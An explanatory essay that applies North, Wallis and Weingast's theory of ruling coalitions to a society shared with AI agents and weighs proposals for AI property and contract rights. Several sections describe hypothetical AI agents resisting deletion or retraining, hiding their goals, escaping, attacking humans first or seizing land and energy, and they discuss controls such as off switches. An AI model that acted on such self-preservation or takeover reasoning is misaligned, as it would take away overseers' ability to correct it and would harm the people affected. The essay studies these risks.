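# Would humans be privileged property holders or an excluded population in a society shared with AI agents?

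## How does a ruling coalition keep order, and where could humans stand in one that includes AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over time and can act, trade or hold assets with little supervision. If such agents came to do most of a society's work and hold most of its force, humans would depend on an order they no longer upheld. On one view they would be protected owners, living on income from property that the agents respect, and on another they would be people whose rights nobody powerful needs to respect. The problem is much older than AI. Through most of recorded history, a minority of powerful groups kept the peace by sharing privileges among themselves and excluding everyone else, and political economists have a theory of what keeps such arrangements stable and who is included in them.

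A few people own a great deal of capital and most own little, so an order that fully respected property rights could keep the large owners rich and do nothing for the majority.

The economist Douglass North, the economic historian John Wallis and the political scientist Barry Weingast sort human societies into three kinds. They sketched the theory in *A Conceptual Framework for Interpreting Recorded Human History* (2006) and developed it in their book *Violence and Social Orders* (2009). The first societies were small bands of foragers. The limited access order appeared between five and ten thousand years ago. In it, a coalition of powerful groups keeps the peace by reserving valuable privileges for its members. They also call it the natural state, because nearly every society of more than a few hundred people has taken this form. In an open access order, nearly all citizens may form organisations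 and compete under the same rules. The first such societies appeared about two hundred years ago, and in 2009 North and colleagues estimated that there were perhaps 25, with 15 per cent of the world's population.

They offer this as a conceptual framework, without a formal model, and use history to illustrate it rather than test it. The framework can help explain what holds an order together, but it can't be used to estimate how likely an outcome is. It is also a theory about people, and applying it to AI agents extends it in a way they did not have in mind.

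### Why armed groups stop fighting

In a band of 25 to 50 people, everyone knows who is prone to violence, and repeated dealings keep most quarrels in check. People in larger groups can't all know one another this well, so social scientists usually explain order there by the state, which the sociologist Max Weber defined by its monopoly on the legitimate use of violence. North and colleagues object that this assumes the monopoly that needs explaining. A king alone is never stronger than his leading followers combined, and he stays king only while he heads a coalition that can beat its rivals. North and colleagues therefore start with several armed groups and no monopoly, and ask how powerful people can credibly promise one another to stop fighting.

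Suppose two specialists in violence live near each other. Each protects a few clients, and each is the other's greatest danger. If they agree to disarm, whoever disarms first risks being killed by the other, so both stay armed and keep fighting. Now suppose they stay armed but divide the district's land, labour and trade between them, and each recognises the other's half. Farms and markets yield more when nobody is burning them, and each leader collects the extra yield from his own half. If the extra is large enough, each can see that the other would lose by attacking, so each can believe the other's promise of peace without a third party to enforce it.

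That extra yield is a rent, meaning income above what an asset or person would earn under open competition, usually secured by privilege. A worker who would accept no less than 10 dollars an hour but gets 15 receives a rent of 5 dollars an hour. Economists tend to regard rents as waste or loot, but in a limited access order they are also the reason for peace, because a leader who starts a war forfeits his own. The order has to limit access because newcomers would compete the rents away, and leaders would then lose their motive for restraint.

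In a footnote to the 2006 paper, North and colleagues concede that the stronger leader would do better to destroy his weaker rival if he could be sure that no other would emerge. They reply that another specialist in violence always arises. That is a fair generalisation about human history, since any large population contains people who can learn to fight. The argument would be weaker if the defeated group had no prospect of producing a serious rival again.

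### Two leaders and a prize

In a hypothetical example of this bargain, two armed leaders share an income of 20 as long as they keep the peace. War destroys part of that income, leaving 16 for the winner, and fighting costs each side 2. If leader A wins with probability *p*, A can expect 16*p* − 2 from war and B can expect 16(1 − *p*) − 2. These amounts always add up to 12, so peace gives the leaders 8 more to share, whatever their relative strength.

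| Chance that A wins | Value of war to A | Value of war to B | Does an even split of 10 each hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 6 | Yes; each side would lose 4 by attacking |
| 75% | 10 | 2 | Only just |
| 87.5% | 12 | 0 | No |
| 90% | 12.4 | −0.4 | No |

An even split is safe when A and B are equally strong, and it stays safe up to the point where A would win three wars in four. Beyond that, A does better by fighting than by settling for 10, so B has to offer more. When A would win nine wars in ten, fighting is worse for B than receiving nothing, so B would accept almost any terms.

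Peace can still hold in the lopsided case. Any division that gives A between 12.4 and 20 is better for both sides than war, and B might keep as much as 7.6. But B's strength no longer guarantees it any share. The division within that range depends on other factors, such as whether B still produces something that A wants, or whether a customary division serves as a focal point (a solution that people converge on because each expects the others to choose it).

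The example also leaves out time. Suppose B expects his chance of winning to fall from one in two to one in ten. He can fight now for 6, or he can wait and take what the stronger side then leaves him, which might be 7.6 or might be nothing. A promise made today does not settle the matter, because A can reopen it later. Real coalitions face the same difficulty because harvests, prices and new techniques keep changing violence potential. This is the capacity of a person or group to do organised harm, and so to make its exclusion damaging to others. A group that has grown stronger demands a larger share. North and colleagues write that violence is likely when the parties misjudge one another's strength in the bargaining, and they give Biafra's war against the rest of Nigeria as one example.

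### Why the elite includes priests and traders

Someone has to produce and collect the rents. In the earliest recorded societies, priests and politicians ran the network that collected output and redistributed it between the powerful and everyone else. A leader may also give one person the sole right to trade across the border. That trader earns a rent and so wants the leader to stay in power. When the leader grants similar rights over worship, justice and education, the result is a dominant coalition, the set of powerful groups whose agreement keeps order in a limited access order. In this vocabulary, an elite is any member of the coalition, whether soldier, ruler, priest or trader.

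Suppose the numerical example also includes a trader whose business adds 4 to total income in peace and nothing in war. If he keeps 2, each leader's share rises to 11, and the even split now holds until A would win 13 wars in 16, up from 12. The trader earns his place because the leaders would lose the income he brings them if they went to war.

A trader's place in the coalition is less secure than a military specialist's, because he earns his share by being useful but depends on someone else's weapons to keep it. Most elites are not military specialists, and North and colleagues observe that each of them must ally with someone who is, in case civil war breaks out. They explain that factions without military resources cannot defend themselves, so a faction that controlled all the force would extract all the surplus available to the coalition.

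The right to form organisations that the state will back is one of the most valuable privileges. People in an informal alliance cooperate only while each finds it worthwhile. A firm or religious house with access to the courts can hold its members to promises they would later like to break, so it can attempt things that unorganised people cannot. A coalition can therefore keep outsiders weak without using force, by refusing to recognise their contracts. In a society shared with AI agents, rules on who may found a company, sue or hold an account would be rules about membership in the coalition, even if they looked technical.

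North and colleagues use the term "double balance" for the requirement that the distribution of economic privilege match the distribution of violence potential and political power. When they don't match, the coalition rearranges itself by "weeding out weaker members" and taking in new strong ones. It can't solve the problem by admitting everyone, because each new member adds strength but dilutes the rents. In a large coalition, the departure of any one member also does less damage, so each member has less leverage from threatening to leave. A group may lose its place merely because others have grown stronger.

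### Fragile, basic and mature orders

Limited access orders vary widely in how much law and organisation they can sustain. In a fragile one, the coalition can barely stay together; in 2009 North and colleagues named Haiti, Somalia and Afghanistan among their examples. Agreements depend on the people who made them, and a bad harvest or a new neighbour can upset the whole arrangement. The little law that exists tends to be simple and to treat people according to rank. The Salic law of the early medieval Franks was largely a list of compensation payments, such as 15 solidi for cutting off another man's middle finger and 600 for killing a count.

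A basic order has durable public institutions with standard ways to settle recurring, dangerous questions, such as who succeeds the ruler and how to divide the spoils of conquest. It supports only organisations tied to the state. A mature order can also support elite organisations outside the state, which requires law that survives changes in the coalition's membership. These are differences of degree, and societies move in both directions. Germany went from mature to basic in the 1930s, when the Nazi regime forced previously independent organisations under state control.

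After Rome expelled its last king, the Senate chose two consuls each year, who led the armies and then stepped down. This rule worked as long as senators believed their colleagues would join them in disciplining a consul who broke it. But the armies grew with the empire, until the Senate had no force that could oppose them. Sulla marched on Rome in 88 BCE and Julius Caesar did the same in 49 BCE, each claiming to restore Roman rights. After a century of civil war, Augustus became emperor. The Senate and many of the Republic's other formal institutions remained, but their functions were quite different. Human owners in a society shared with AI agents might likewise keep their titles and offices and still lose the protection these once gave them.

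### The doorstep to an open order

North and colleagues identify three "doorstep conditions" for a society to move from privilege to equal rules. Each can arise inside a limited access order because it serves the elites.

**Law among elites.** Courts must apply the rules without bias, at least in cases between elites. The rules may still differ by rank, as long as people of the same rank are treated alike. English land law took more than five centuries to meet this standard. Henry I promised in 1100 that heirs could take possession of their inheritance after paying a just fee, but an act of Parliament completed a common law of property for elite landowners only in 1660. Once these landowners all held the same right, an attack on one owner's land set a precedent against the others, so they had a common interest in resisting it.

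A corporation can outlive its members, unlike a partnership, which must re-form when a partner dies. A state must have the same continuity as a corporation, or its promises lapse with the people who made them. Roman emperors, for example, left wills that disposed of their property and named the next emperor, but their successors routinely ignored the wills.

**Unified control of the military** means that one organisation controls all the armed forces, and credible conventions govern when it may use them against members of the coalition. North and colleagues consider this the hardest condition to attain. A faction that seizes all the weapons without accepting such conventions creates a tyranny, and the unarmed groups have no reason to believe anything it tells them. The conventions are credible because non-military organisations are strong enough to punish a breach, for instance through economic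 sanctions.

Together these conditions let elites deal with one another as holders of a legal status, not only as people they know personally. Privileges can then become impersonal rights, which attach to a legal category rather than to a named person or personal tie, and elites have sometimes found it in their interest to extend such rights beyond their own circle. Meeting these conditions does not compel a society to become an open access order. Athens, republican Rome and the city-states of Renaissance Italy all seem to have met them, and none made the transition. Britain, France and the United States did so in the nineteenth century, over roughly fifty to eighty years. By the 2006 paper's count, only eight countries had done so since the Second World War.

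In an open access order, competition keeps order, as rents did before. Anyone who meets the same minimal conditions can found a party or a firm, and many people do. In 1997 the United States had one formal business organisation for every 13 inhabitants. New entrants erode existing rents. A government that used its monopoly of force against its opponents would face thousands of organisations able to coordinate against it, and would risk losing office.

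In a review of the book for Econlib, the economist Arnold Kling raised the possibility that an open order becomes a disguised limited order as the state expands, and he pointed to large banks, public-sector unions and the regulated professions in the United States. He claimed only that rents there are larger, and the competition that should erode them weaker, than the theory suggests, not that the country had returned to the natural state. If he is right, equal rights in law are weak evidence of an open order, and that would include identical constitutional rights for humans and AI agents.

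### The places open to humans

The theory offers four positions that a human being might hold in a society with powerful AI agents.

| Position | What the person holds | What stops others from taking it |
|---|---|---|
| Elite with rents | A privileged income and the right to form organisations | Other members of the coalition would lose by driving this one out |
| Client of a patron | Some safety for person and property, through a personal tie | The patron gains more from the tie than protection costs |
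| Excluded person without a patron | Whatever nobody stronger wants | Nothing dependable |
| Equal citizen of an open access order | Impersonal rights, the same as everyone else's | Courts, rival parties and organisations that can punish a breach |

Clients belong to the excluded population in the wider sense, because they are outside the coalition and are not allowed to form their own organisations. Unlike the people in the third row, they have a patron.

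The hopeful picture of humans as protected owners puts them in the first row, but they fit poorly there. The priests and traders of the theory have no armies, but they do work that the armed members would miss. A rentier lives on income from property and does no work that others need, so without him the coalition would lose no service and have one fewer claim to meet. He might still keep his income, because his title is part of a body of law that the strong members want for their own reasons. This protection differs from the grain merchant's, which came from his usefulness, and it applies only to humans who own enough to live on.

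Clients have less security. According to North and colleagues, a client can trust the patron because, over the years, the client's payments are worth more to the patron than protection costs him. Clients also supply force, since a patron's power to protect them depends partly on their ability to hurt other patrons' clients. A person who could offer neither payment nor force would need a patron with another motive, such as a wish for votes or personal attachment.

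Kling, in *North, Weingast, and Wallis*, a short restatement of the theory, writes that people outside the coalition cannot get rich but can at least live in peace and security. North and colleagues agree that everyone gains when violence falls. But they add that the order does not depend on people outside the elite for its survival, so those people cannot credibly threaten it and therefore cannot rely on its promises to protect their rights, whatever the constitution says. Kling's "peace and security" describes societies in which outsiders' labour produced the rents, so the coalition had a stake in keeping them alive and at work. Even there, how outsiders fared varied widely, and the theory gives no reason to expect peace and security for a population whose labour nobody wants.

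Equal citizenship would require the most of the order as a whole. Humans and AI agents would have to come under the same courts, organisations founded by either would have to last, and whoever controlled the armed forces would have to answer to both. It is also the only position in the table that a person without property could hold securely. Most people own little, so the survival of an open order matters more to them than the safety of property titles.

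### Owners with machines, or machines as owners

Two quite different coalitions could rule a society in which AI does most of the work and holds most of the force.

In one possible coalition, the members are human, and a small number of people or organisations own AI systems that obey them. The owners then hold the systems' violence potential, much as a medieval lord held that of his retainers, except that retainers could desert or make demands. This arrangement divides humans into privileged and excluded groups. Large owners are full elites because they have both wealth and the means of violence. Everyone else is a client, an excluded person or, if open institutions survive, a citizen.

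In the other coalition, the members are autonomous AI agents that hold assets, make agreements and control force on their own account. The line may then separate AI agents from all humans, rich or poor. A billionaire would have a claim to income but no means of defending it. He would be in the position of leader B in the worked example, with one chance in ten or worse.

The distinction between a coalition of owners and a coalition of AI agents is clear in principle but could be hard to draw in practice. Owners command an AI system only as long as it obeys them, just as the Roman Senate commanded its consuls only as long as they obeyed. A coalition of owners could therefore become a coalition of agents without any change in property records, and the owners might be slow to notice.

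The dispute over humans' position is mainly about how a coalition of autonomous agents would behave. One side predicts that the agents would keep to a shared law of property because they would have different aims, need to trade and settle disputes with one another, and want rules that nobody bends for convenience. Taking property from its human owners would put every other title in doubt. On this view, the agents would enforce human property rights as they enforce their own, and human owners would live on income from their property, perhaps with a shrinking share of a growing total. People without property would depend on public provision or on gifts from property owners.

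The other side predicts that the coalition would protect those who could fight or do needed work, as other coalitions have. Humans who could do neither would be among the weaker members it weeds out. The coalition would then expropriate them, which means taking their property without consent or fair payment, by force or by changing the law. The agents might do this quietly by creating a separate legal category for human holdings and taxing it more heavily or refusing to hear cases about it, while leaving their own property untouched.

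The same chapter of *Violence and Social Orders* offers support to both sides. North and colleagues write that identical rights are easier to defend than individual privileges, because compromising one elite's right sets a precedent against all of them. They also write that formal laws at odds with the distribution of interests in the coalition will not be enforced for long, "even if they remain on the books". Which point applies depends on whether AI agents would see human owners as holding the same right they do, or could single humans out with little harm to themselves.

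If human owners command the machines, the same disagreement is about what happens to other people. If law holds, as one side expects, the majority will keep their votes, their courts and their public income even though the owners no longer need them as soldiers or workers. If protection follows force, as the other side expects, the owners will let these lapse while the owners' own property stays safe.

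## Would trade with humans give AI agents enough reason to respect human rights?

In the coalitions that North and colleagues describe, traders had no armies but kept their share because the armed members would have lost income by driving them out. Humans might hold a similar place among AI agents, given the right laws. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026) argue that the law should let AI agents own property, make binding contracts and sue anyone who harms them, because each side would then earn more by trading with the other than by destroying it.

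### AI systems as property

In late 2026 AI systems have no legal rights or duties. As Salib and Goldstein describe the law, an AI system is property, like other software, and its owner may copy, alter or delete it at will. If someone promises to pay an AI agent and then refuses, the agent cannot sue, and anything it earns belongs to its owner. Corporations aren't human either, yet courts let them hold assets, sign contracts and sue in their own names, so the proposal would extend an existing kind of right to a new holder. But Idaho passed a law in 2022 against granting personhood to artificial intelligence, and Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising it in 2024. Contract and property law in the United States is mostly state law, so these states would probably have to amend their bans to adopt the proposal.

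The argument concerns AI agents that can anticipate what humans will do and whose goals differ somewhat from human goals. These agents have what Salib and Goldstein call moderate power, meaning that humans can't reliably control them, but they can't be sure of defeating humans.

A company that owns an agent like this has good reason to delete or retrain it, because a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. Deletion or retraining would stop the agent from achieving its own goals, which gives it reason to resist. If it does, the police and the government will side with the owner. Each side then has reason to make any attack final, because an agent that harmed only one chief executive would still face everyone else, and humans who disabled an agent only temporarily could expect it to strike back.

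Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-by-two game. "Attack" means any action that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, including shutdown and retraining. "Ignore" means leaving the other side alone. The first number in each cell is what the AI agents get, and the second is what humans get.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI agents attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
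| **AI agents ignore** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

If humans ignore the agents, the agents get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring humans. If humans attack, the agents get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the agents in both cases, and the same holds for humans. This is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked.

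The two armed leaders in the earlier example could keep the peace when they were equally strong because each expected to lose by fighting. Equal strength doesn't help here because whoever strikes an unprepared opponent takes nearly everything, and the result depends on that advantage. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

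They also treat all humans as one player, though they point out that the company that shuts an agent down keeps the benefit while everyone bears the risk of retaliation. The proposed rights would also affect people unequally. An AI company would lose valuable property, and people who own little would gain only if the agents wanted to buy something from them.

### Why contracts might work where threats fail

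Punishment would not deter AI agents that already expect to be deleted. A right not to be deleted might help, but only under some assumptions. With the payoffs above, humans could put the agents to work, keep 3,500 and leave them 1,500, which is more than the 1,000 the agents would get by fighting. But if a one-sided attack yields only 3,999, no such bargain exists, because humans can't give the agents more than 1,000 and still keep the 3,000 they would get by leaving them alone. Granting this right would also reduce humans' own gains, and the agents would expect humans to withdraw it when the loss became large.

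A contract not to attack would be useless, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. Courts can enforce smaller contracts, such as one in which humans might give an agent computing time in exchange for a vaccine design. In Salib and Goldstein's model of a single exchange, each side gets a payoff of 3 if both keep their word and 1 if neither does. Without a court, someone who takes the goods and gives nothing in return gets 5 and the victim gets 0, so neither side dares to deal. If the victim can sue, cheating brings only 2, so both sides do better by keeping their word.

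Contracts need support from other rights. An agent gains nothing from a sale if its owner can seize the proceeds, so it needs property rights. It also needs the right to sue over deliberate harm under tort law, because an offer from someone who may lawfully destroy it is closer to a threat. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and confiscated their assets. The example also counts against their wider argument, because it shows that some people can profit from robbing a group that is valuable to society as a whole. Persecuting the merchants damaged Portugal's trade, but the Inquisition kept what it seized while others bore most of the loss.

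In the last step, the game is repeated, and in each round both sides can attack or trade. An attack ends the game, while a completed sale brings each side 3 and lets them trade again. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein conclude that self-interest would then keep both sides at peace.

Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace between groups of humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with one another have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases the other side could still work, buy and sell, so these findings don't show what happens when one side has nothing left to offer.

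### What the 1,667 rounds leave out

Salib and Goldstein say the payoffs are only illustrative, so 1,667 is not a forecast. A larger problem is that the model leaves out what an attacker has already earned. An agent that attacks after 1,000 rounds of trade ends up with 5,000 in total, as though the attack had erased the 3,000 it earned from trade. If attackers keep their earnings, past trade gives them no reason for restraint. Trade then deters an attack at any point only if the trade still to come is worth more than attacking, which in this model means at least 1,667 further rounds.

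The calculation also leaves out discounting, the lower value that people put on gains that come later or may never come. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more rounds. That holds if each round is worth 0.05 per cent less than the one before, in which case the total from trade passes 5,000 after about 3,600 rounds. But if each round is worth 0.1 per cent less, all future trade adds up to only 3,000, so attacking yields more however long the trade could last.

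Both sides must also trust each other. Salib and Goldstein concede that contract rights leave two stable outcomes: both sides trade or both attack. A side that tries to trade with an attacker gets nothing. If the payoff from trade is 5,001, a side should choose to trade only if it is more than 99.9 per cent sure that the other will too. If the payoff is 10,000, one chance in six is enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights early, while AI agents are still weak and humans could simply take their labour. Giving up that option would be a sacrifice, which would show that humans meant to trade. The law could then serve as a focal point for both sides.

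For trade to give AI agents enough reason to respect human rights, it must also have no foreseeable end. In the 2025 podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan suggested that both sides might expect AI agents to outgrow any need for humans. Humans would then want to strike before that happened, and the agents would want to strike before the humans did. Salib agreed that if trade were predictably going to end soon, conflict would probably start now. But he argued that the end is hard to predict, because human labour could stay useful for much longer than most people expect.

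Even so, Salib and Goldstein accept that trade can't restrain every AI agent. An agent would have no reason to bargain if it could defeat humans while losing almost nothing, or if it had all the time, chips and energy it could use. Contract rights might even help agents reach that position and speed the loss of human influence, because agents could grow rich enough to buy weapons or improve themselves. Salib and Goldstein would therefore pair the rights with duties. The law could forbid agents to improve their own abilities without human oversight, or to invest in weapons and political influence, and it could require them to report how they use their computing power. They would also deny agents the right to copy themselves freely or keep their activities private.

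They suggest that humans prepare ways to make an attack damaging for the AI agents themselves, such as a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips. An off switch that only sometimes worked would also help. Although trade raises the value of peace, the proposal still depends a great deal on humans being able to do serious damage.

### When a human's work no longer pays for a human's life

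The argument that humans and AI agents would keep trading relies on comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less by doing it than others would, even if others are better at it.

Suppose an AI agent can use an hour of chip time to do research worth 100 dollars or to direct robots that repair 10 server racks. In an hour, a human can do research worth 1 dollar or repair 2 racks. The agent is better at both, but it gives up 10 dollars of research for each rack it repairs, while the human gives up only 50 cents. At any price between 50 cents and 10 dollars a rack, both gain if the agent pays the human to do the repairs. The human could earn up to 20 dollars an hour, or 160 dollars in an eight-hour day.

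Salib and Goldstein, drawing on the economist Noah Smith, note that an AI agent can benefit from trading with humans however capable it becomes. The more valuable its best work is, the more it will pay humans to do its other tasks. But the gain may go almost entirely to one side. According to an Econlib article on AI, comparative advantage does not determine how the two parties share the benefits. It also does not guarantee that the human can live on the wage.

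| Conditions | Most an agent would pay for a day's repairs | Cost of keeping the worker alive for a day | Can the worker live on the wage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips are scarce; land and energy are plentiful | $160 | $5 | Yes, if the wage is near the maximum |
| Chips are plentiful, and an hour's use is worth only $1 | $1.60 | $5 | No |
| Land and energy are scarce | $160 | $400 | No |

In the second row, the agent can do the repairs itself at a cost of 10 cents a rack, so it won't pay the human more than that. In the third row, the human's work is as valuable as in the first. But the land and energy that support the worker for a day could instead run chips for four hours and produce research worth 400 dollars. The agents will bid up the price of land and energy accordingly, and a worker with no other income won't be able to afford food.

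In the third case, how humans fare depends on what they own. Someone who owns the land can rent it to the agents and live well without working. But an agent with enough force to take the land would gain at least 240 dollars a day by doing so, even without the owner's labour. Comparative advantage shows that two parties do better by trading than by leaving each other alone, but not that the stronger party does better by trading than by taking what the weaker one has.

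Salib and Goldstein recognise this limit. If energy is the main constraint on AI agents, they write, the agents will have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that chips will be the bottleneck, since humans don't need advanced chips to live, and add that a powerful agent short of energy might build fusion reactors. Chips may be the bottleneck in the early years. But chip factories need land, energy and materials, so agents that can build more factories will respond to a chip shortage by using more of the resources humans need. Comparative advantage would protect human workers only while something else slowed that expansion.

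Humans might also remain better than AI at some tasks. Salib and Goldstein mention delicate manual work, and the possibility that agents trained on human writing will prefer humans for certain jobs. As AI makes other goods cheaper, the remaining human work could take a larger share of spending, as services did when farming and manufacturing became more efficient. But Salib and Goldstein expect that AI will eventually do every valuable task more efficiently than humans. In the interview with Filan, Salib accepted that an oversupply of workers could push wages almost to zero.

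### Why people do not trade with ants

Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, rejects the common argument that AI agents wouldn't bargain with humans, just as humans don't trade with ants. She argues that people don't trade with ants because nobody can tell the ants what to do or promise them payment, whereas AI agents will be able to talk to humans. Ants could do work that people would pay for, such as cleaning pipes, chasing away pests or mending cracks that no hand can reach. She estimates that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about 5 dollars' worth of food a day, while a human cleaner costs around 35 dollars an hour. People can't get this work by force, because killing the ants yields only their dirt and a few crumbs.

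Grace's argument shows that a large gap in power doesn't rule out trade. But part of what she calls a communication problem is a lack of ability. Ants can't keep a promise or adapt a task to a new purpose, and an advanced AI agent might find humans too limited as well. Filan gives the example of humans sweeping around server racks so delicate that an AI agent would need more effort to explain which broom is safe for which part than to do the job itself. Grace replies that useful bargains don't need many shared concepts. She is surely right about simple work, but that is also the work AI agents could automate most easily.

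Grace concedes a more important difference, which is that ants can do things humans can't, whereas AI systems will probably learn to do everything humans do. At that point, humans will be less useful to AI systems than talking ants would be to humans. She expects this to take time, and it may not happen as soon as AI becomes powerful.

In her simplest example of a possible bargain, the ants leave the house and, in return, people don't kill them. Both sides would be better off than if people exterminated the ants. But the ants would be bargaining under threat, and they would lose their home. Humans could similarly still be able to talk to AI agents and make trades like this one without having any rights that the agents respected.

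### Barnett's case for freeing AI agents

*Consider granting AIs freedom*, by the researcher Matthew Barnett, builds on Salib and Goldstein's proposal. Barnett expects AI agents with goals of their own to appear before any of them can take over the world. If humans can modify or delete these agents whenever they like, the agents will have reason to hide their goals and try to escape. Humans will then respond with closer monitoring, and the agents will become better at deception.

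Barnett's example is an AI agent of roughly human ability that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. If it committed theft or fraud, humans might shut it down, and it would make no paperclips. If it can own property, it can earn money and buy paperclips openly. Barnett would still keep some controls on AI agents, and he excludes any agent that values theft for its own sake. He thinks humans would lose little by letting AI agents own property if the agents turned out to share human goals, because the agents could give their income back to humans.

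A commenter on the post objected that this is like giving burglars money so they won't break in. Whatever the law allows, an agent may still gain by secretly breaking it. An agent that is free to own property might still expect to profit from releasing a disease that makes its human business partners ill, if it thought it would probably not be caught. Barnett answered that humans also want different things and mostly live in peace, and he cited the political scientist James Fearon's argument that war comes from failures of bargaining rather than from differing values alone. The commenter replied that most humans strongly want to fit in with the people around them, and that AI agents may not.

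Barnett's argument works best for the agent he describes, which is about as capable as a human and faces a real risk of capture. Property gives this agent something to lose, so fines and other penalties can deter it. They become less effective as agents become harder to catch or shut down.

### Growth, and who receives it

Salib and Goldstein later made a second argument for AI rights, based on economic growth. In the Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, they compare AI agents under present law to serfs and slaves. Unfree workers have little reason to work hard or invent anything, and they can't move to jobs where they would produce more. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's industrial output by 39 to 86 per cent and its total output by nearly 18 per cent. They expect AI agents with goals of their own to hold back effort in the same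 way.

They accept that AI agents would keep part of what they earned. Even if the agents consumed half of all resources, humans would be better off once the economy was more than twice as large as it would have been without AI rights. If those rights raised annual growth from 3 to 5 per cent, the economy would reach that size in about 36 years.

This calculation assumes that the agents' share stops at half. If it kept rising, humans might never catch up. The comparison with serfdom is also imperfect, because the Russian serfs who gained from being freed were part of the human population whose welfare was at stake. Income earned by AI agents would not go to humans, who would benefit only through cheaper goods, inventions, wages or transfers.

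People who own little capital and can't live on a wage would depend mostly on transfers. Salib and Goldstein propose to deal with inequality "in the usual way", by taxing large fortunes, whether humans or AI agents hold them, and redistributing the money. This requires a government that can collect taxes from the agents and still answers to people whose work it doesn't need. Trade can't guarantee such a government once humans have little left to sell, so humans who do no work would have to depend on something else for their safety, such as the agents' own need for secure property.

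## Why would AI agents leave property with humans who contribute nothing?

Even if AI agents no longer wanted to buy human labour, they might leave human property alone to keep their own safe. This argument covers only humans who own something. The economist Robin Hanson made an early version in 1994. Grace later explained how law could protect people who have no force of their own, and the blogger Guive Assadi has based a proposal for AI property rights on similar reasoning.

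### From short people to retirees

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) is about uploads, computer models of particular people's brains that think and work as those people would. Hanson expected uploads to take over much of the work and push wages down, because they could copy themselves. Ordinary people with a spread of investments could stop working and still grow richer, but those who had only their wages would lose out unless the government taxed uploads to compensate them.

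Hanson then asked why the uploads wouldn't seize the capital. He compared them to short people, who could revolt tonight and kill all the tall people, but know that blond people might be next and that nobody can say where it would end. Many short people also have tall friends. He added that violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners. He therefore wanted uploads to live among ordinary people and borrow and trade through the same institutions, and thought it unwise to treat them as property or tax them especially heavily.

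An upload would start with a human's memories and affections, which an AI agent may lack. In 2009 Hanson extended the argument to robots of any kind. He asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would want a place where they could sell their skills, buy things cheaply and live without fear of theft, and would care much less about its people's values. A retiree would not even need a market for his skills. Once robots were vastly more capable than people, all humans would be in the retiree's position, and they would need the robots to apply the same law to humans as to each other. Hanson thought that in such a rich economy even a retirement income would buy a comfortable place, though not a central one.

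Some readers replied that the robots might exterminate everyone. Hanson (2009), in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, answered that the rest of society could already kill retirees or the idle rich and take their property. But this would take a lot of resources to organise, so the victims would have to own enough to make it worthwhile. The first success would make the next one easier and give everyone more reason to be afraid. Victims with friends and business partners throughout society would also hear of the plan early, and could retaliate or suggest that the plotters rob someone else.

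Hanson's example of retirees favors his argument because they are other people's parents, they can vote, and most people expect to retire one day. Grace points out that we can't tell from the safety of such groups whether law or sympathy protects them. She suggests looking at people whom most others wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals, some foreigners and hated minorities. Her impression is that they fare much worse than others but usually better than they would without law, though she says she hasn't studied the question extensively.

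### Law as a standing majority

Grace argues that law can deter AI agents from robbing weak owners when there are many agents. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants until a stronger one forms, and the fighting harms everyone. Law lets agents avoid this because a very large group commits itself in advance to take the victim's side in any smaller conflict, so an agent that robs a weak owner has to fight the whole group. Pessimists often reason instead from a case with one powerful agent and one person, in which the agent would steal the person's property if it could use it better than the person does and would gain more than it lost by stealing it.

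The victim's own strength hardly matters under this arrangement. In the example of the two armed leaders, B could count on a share only because A would lose something in a war. A human owner under Grace's kind of law could be defenceless and still safe, as long as the agents with most of the power kept their commitment.

AI agents might instead agree to rob humans together. Grace gives two reasons why this would be difficult, and neither depends on human feelings. First, a plotter has to win over agents who hold most of the power before anyone loyal to the law hears of the plot. Everyone the plotter approaches risks punishment just for keeping quiet, and the plot becomes easier to detect as it grows. The second reason is the fear of being robbed next, which Hanson described. After a successful robbery, the winners belong to a smaller group whose members have just learned that robbing a minority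 works. Some agents may be sure of staying on the winning side, but they may be too few to form a majority on their own.

Grace also says that AI agents might lack the compassion that makes people reluctant to join an attack and the conformity that makes them stay with the existing order. Conformity could also speed up a collapse, because once enough agents had changed sides, the rest would follow faster.

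### Alaska and War Communism

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, asks why the other 49 American states don't take everything Alaskans own. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is about 1 trillion dollars. The other states could amend the constitution to remove Alaskans' rights, and they would win any war that followed. Assadi accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks they hold back mainly because the seizure would destroy trust in property everywhere. Owners would fear being next, and even people who felt safe would find less to buy, because others would stop working and investing.

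Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. He wants AI agents with stable goals to have the right to earn wages, make contracts and own property, so that they too would have something to lose. Unlike Salib and Goldstein, he doesn't assume that the agents would want to hire humans. Humans could live entirely on income from land and companies they owned.

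Dividing Alaska's 1 trillion dollars among some 340 million other Americans would give each a single payment of about 3,000 dollars. That might be too little to justify a constitutional crisis even if nobody feared that their own property would be taken next. Interviewing Assadi for the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan added that Alaskans own guns and that other Americans can easily imagine being in their place. AI agents might not identify with humans in the same way.

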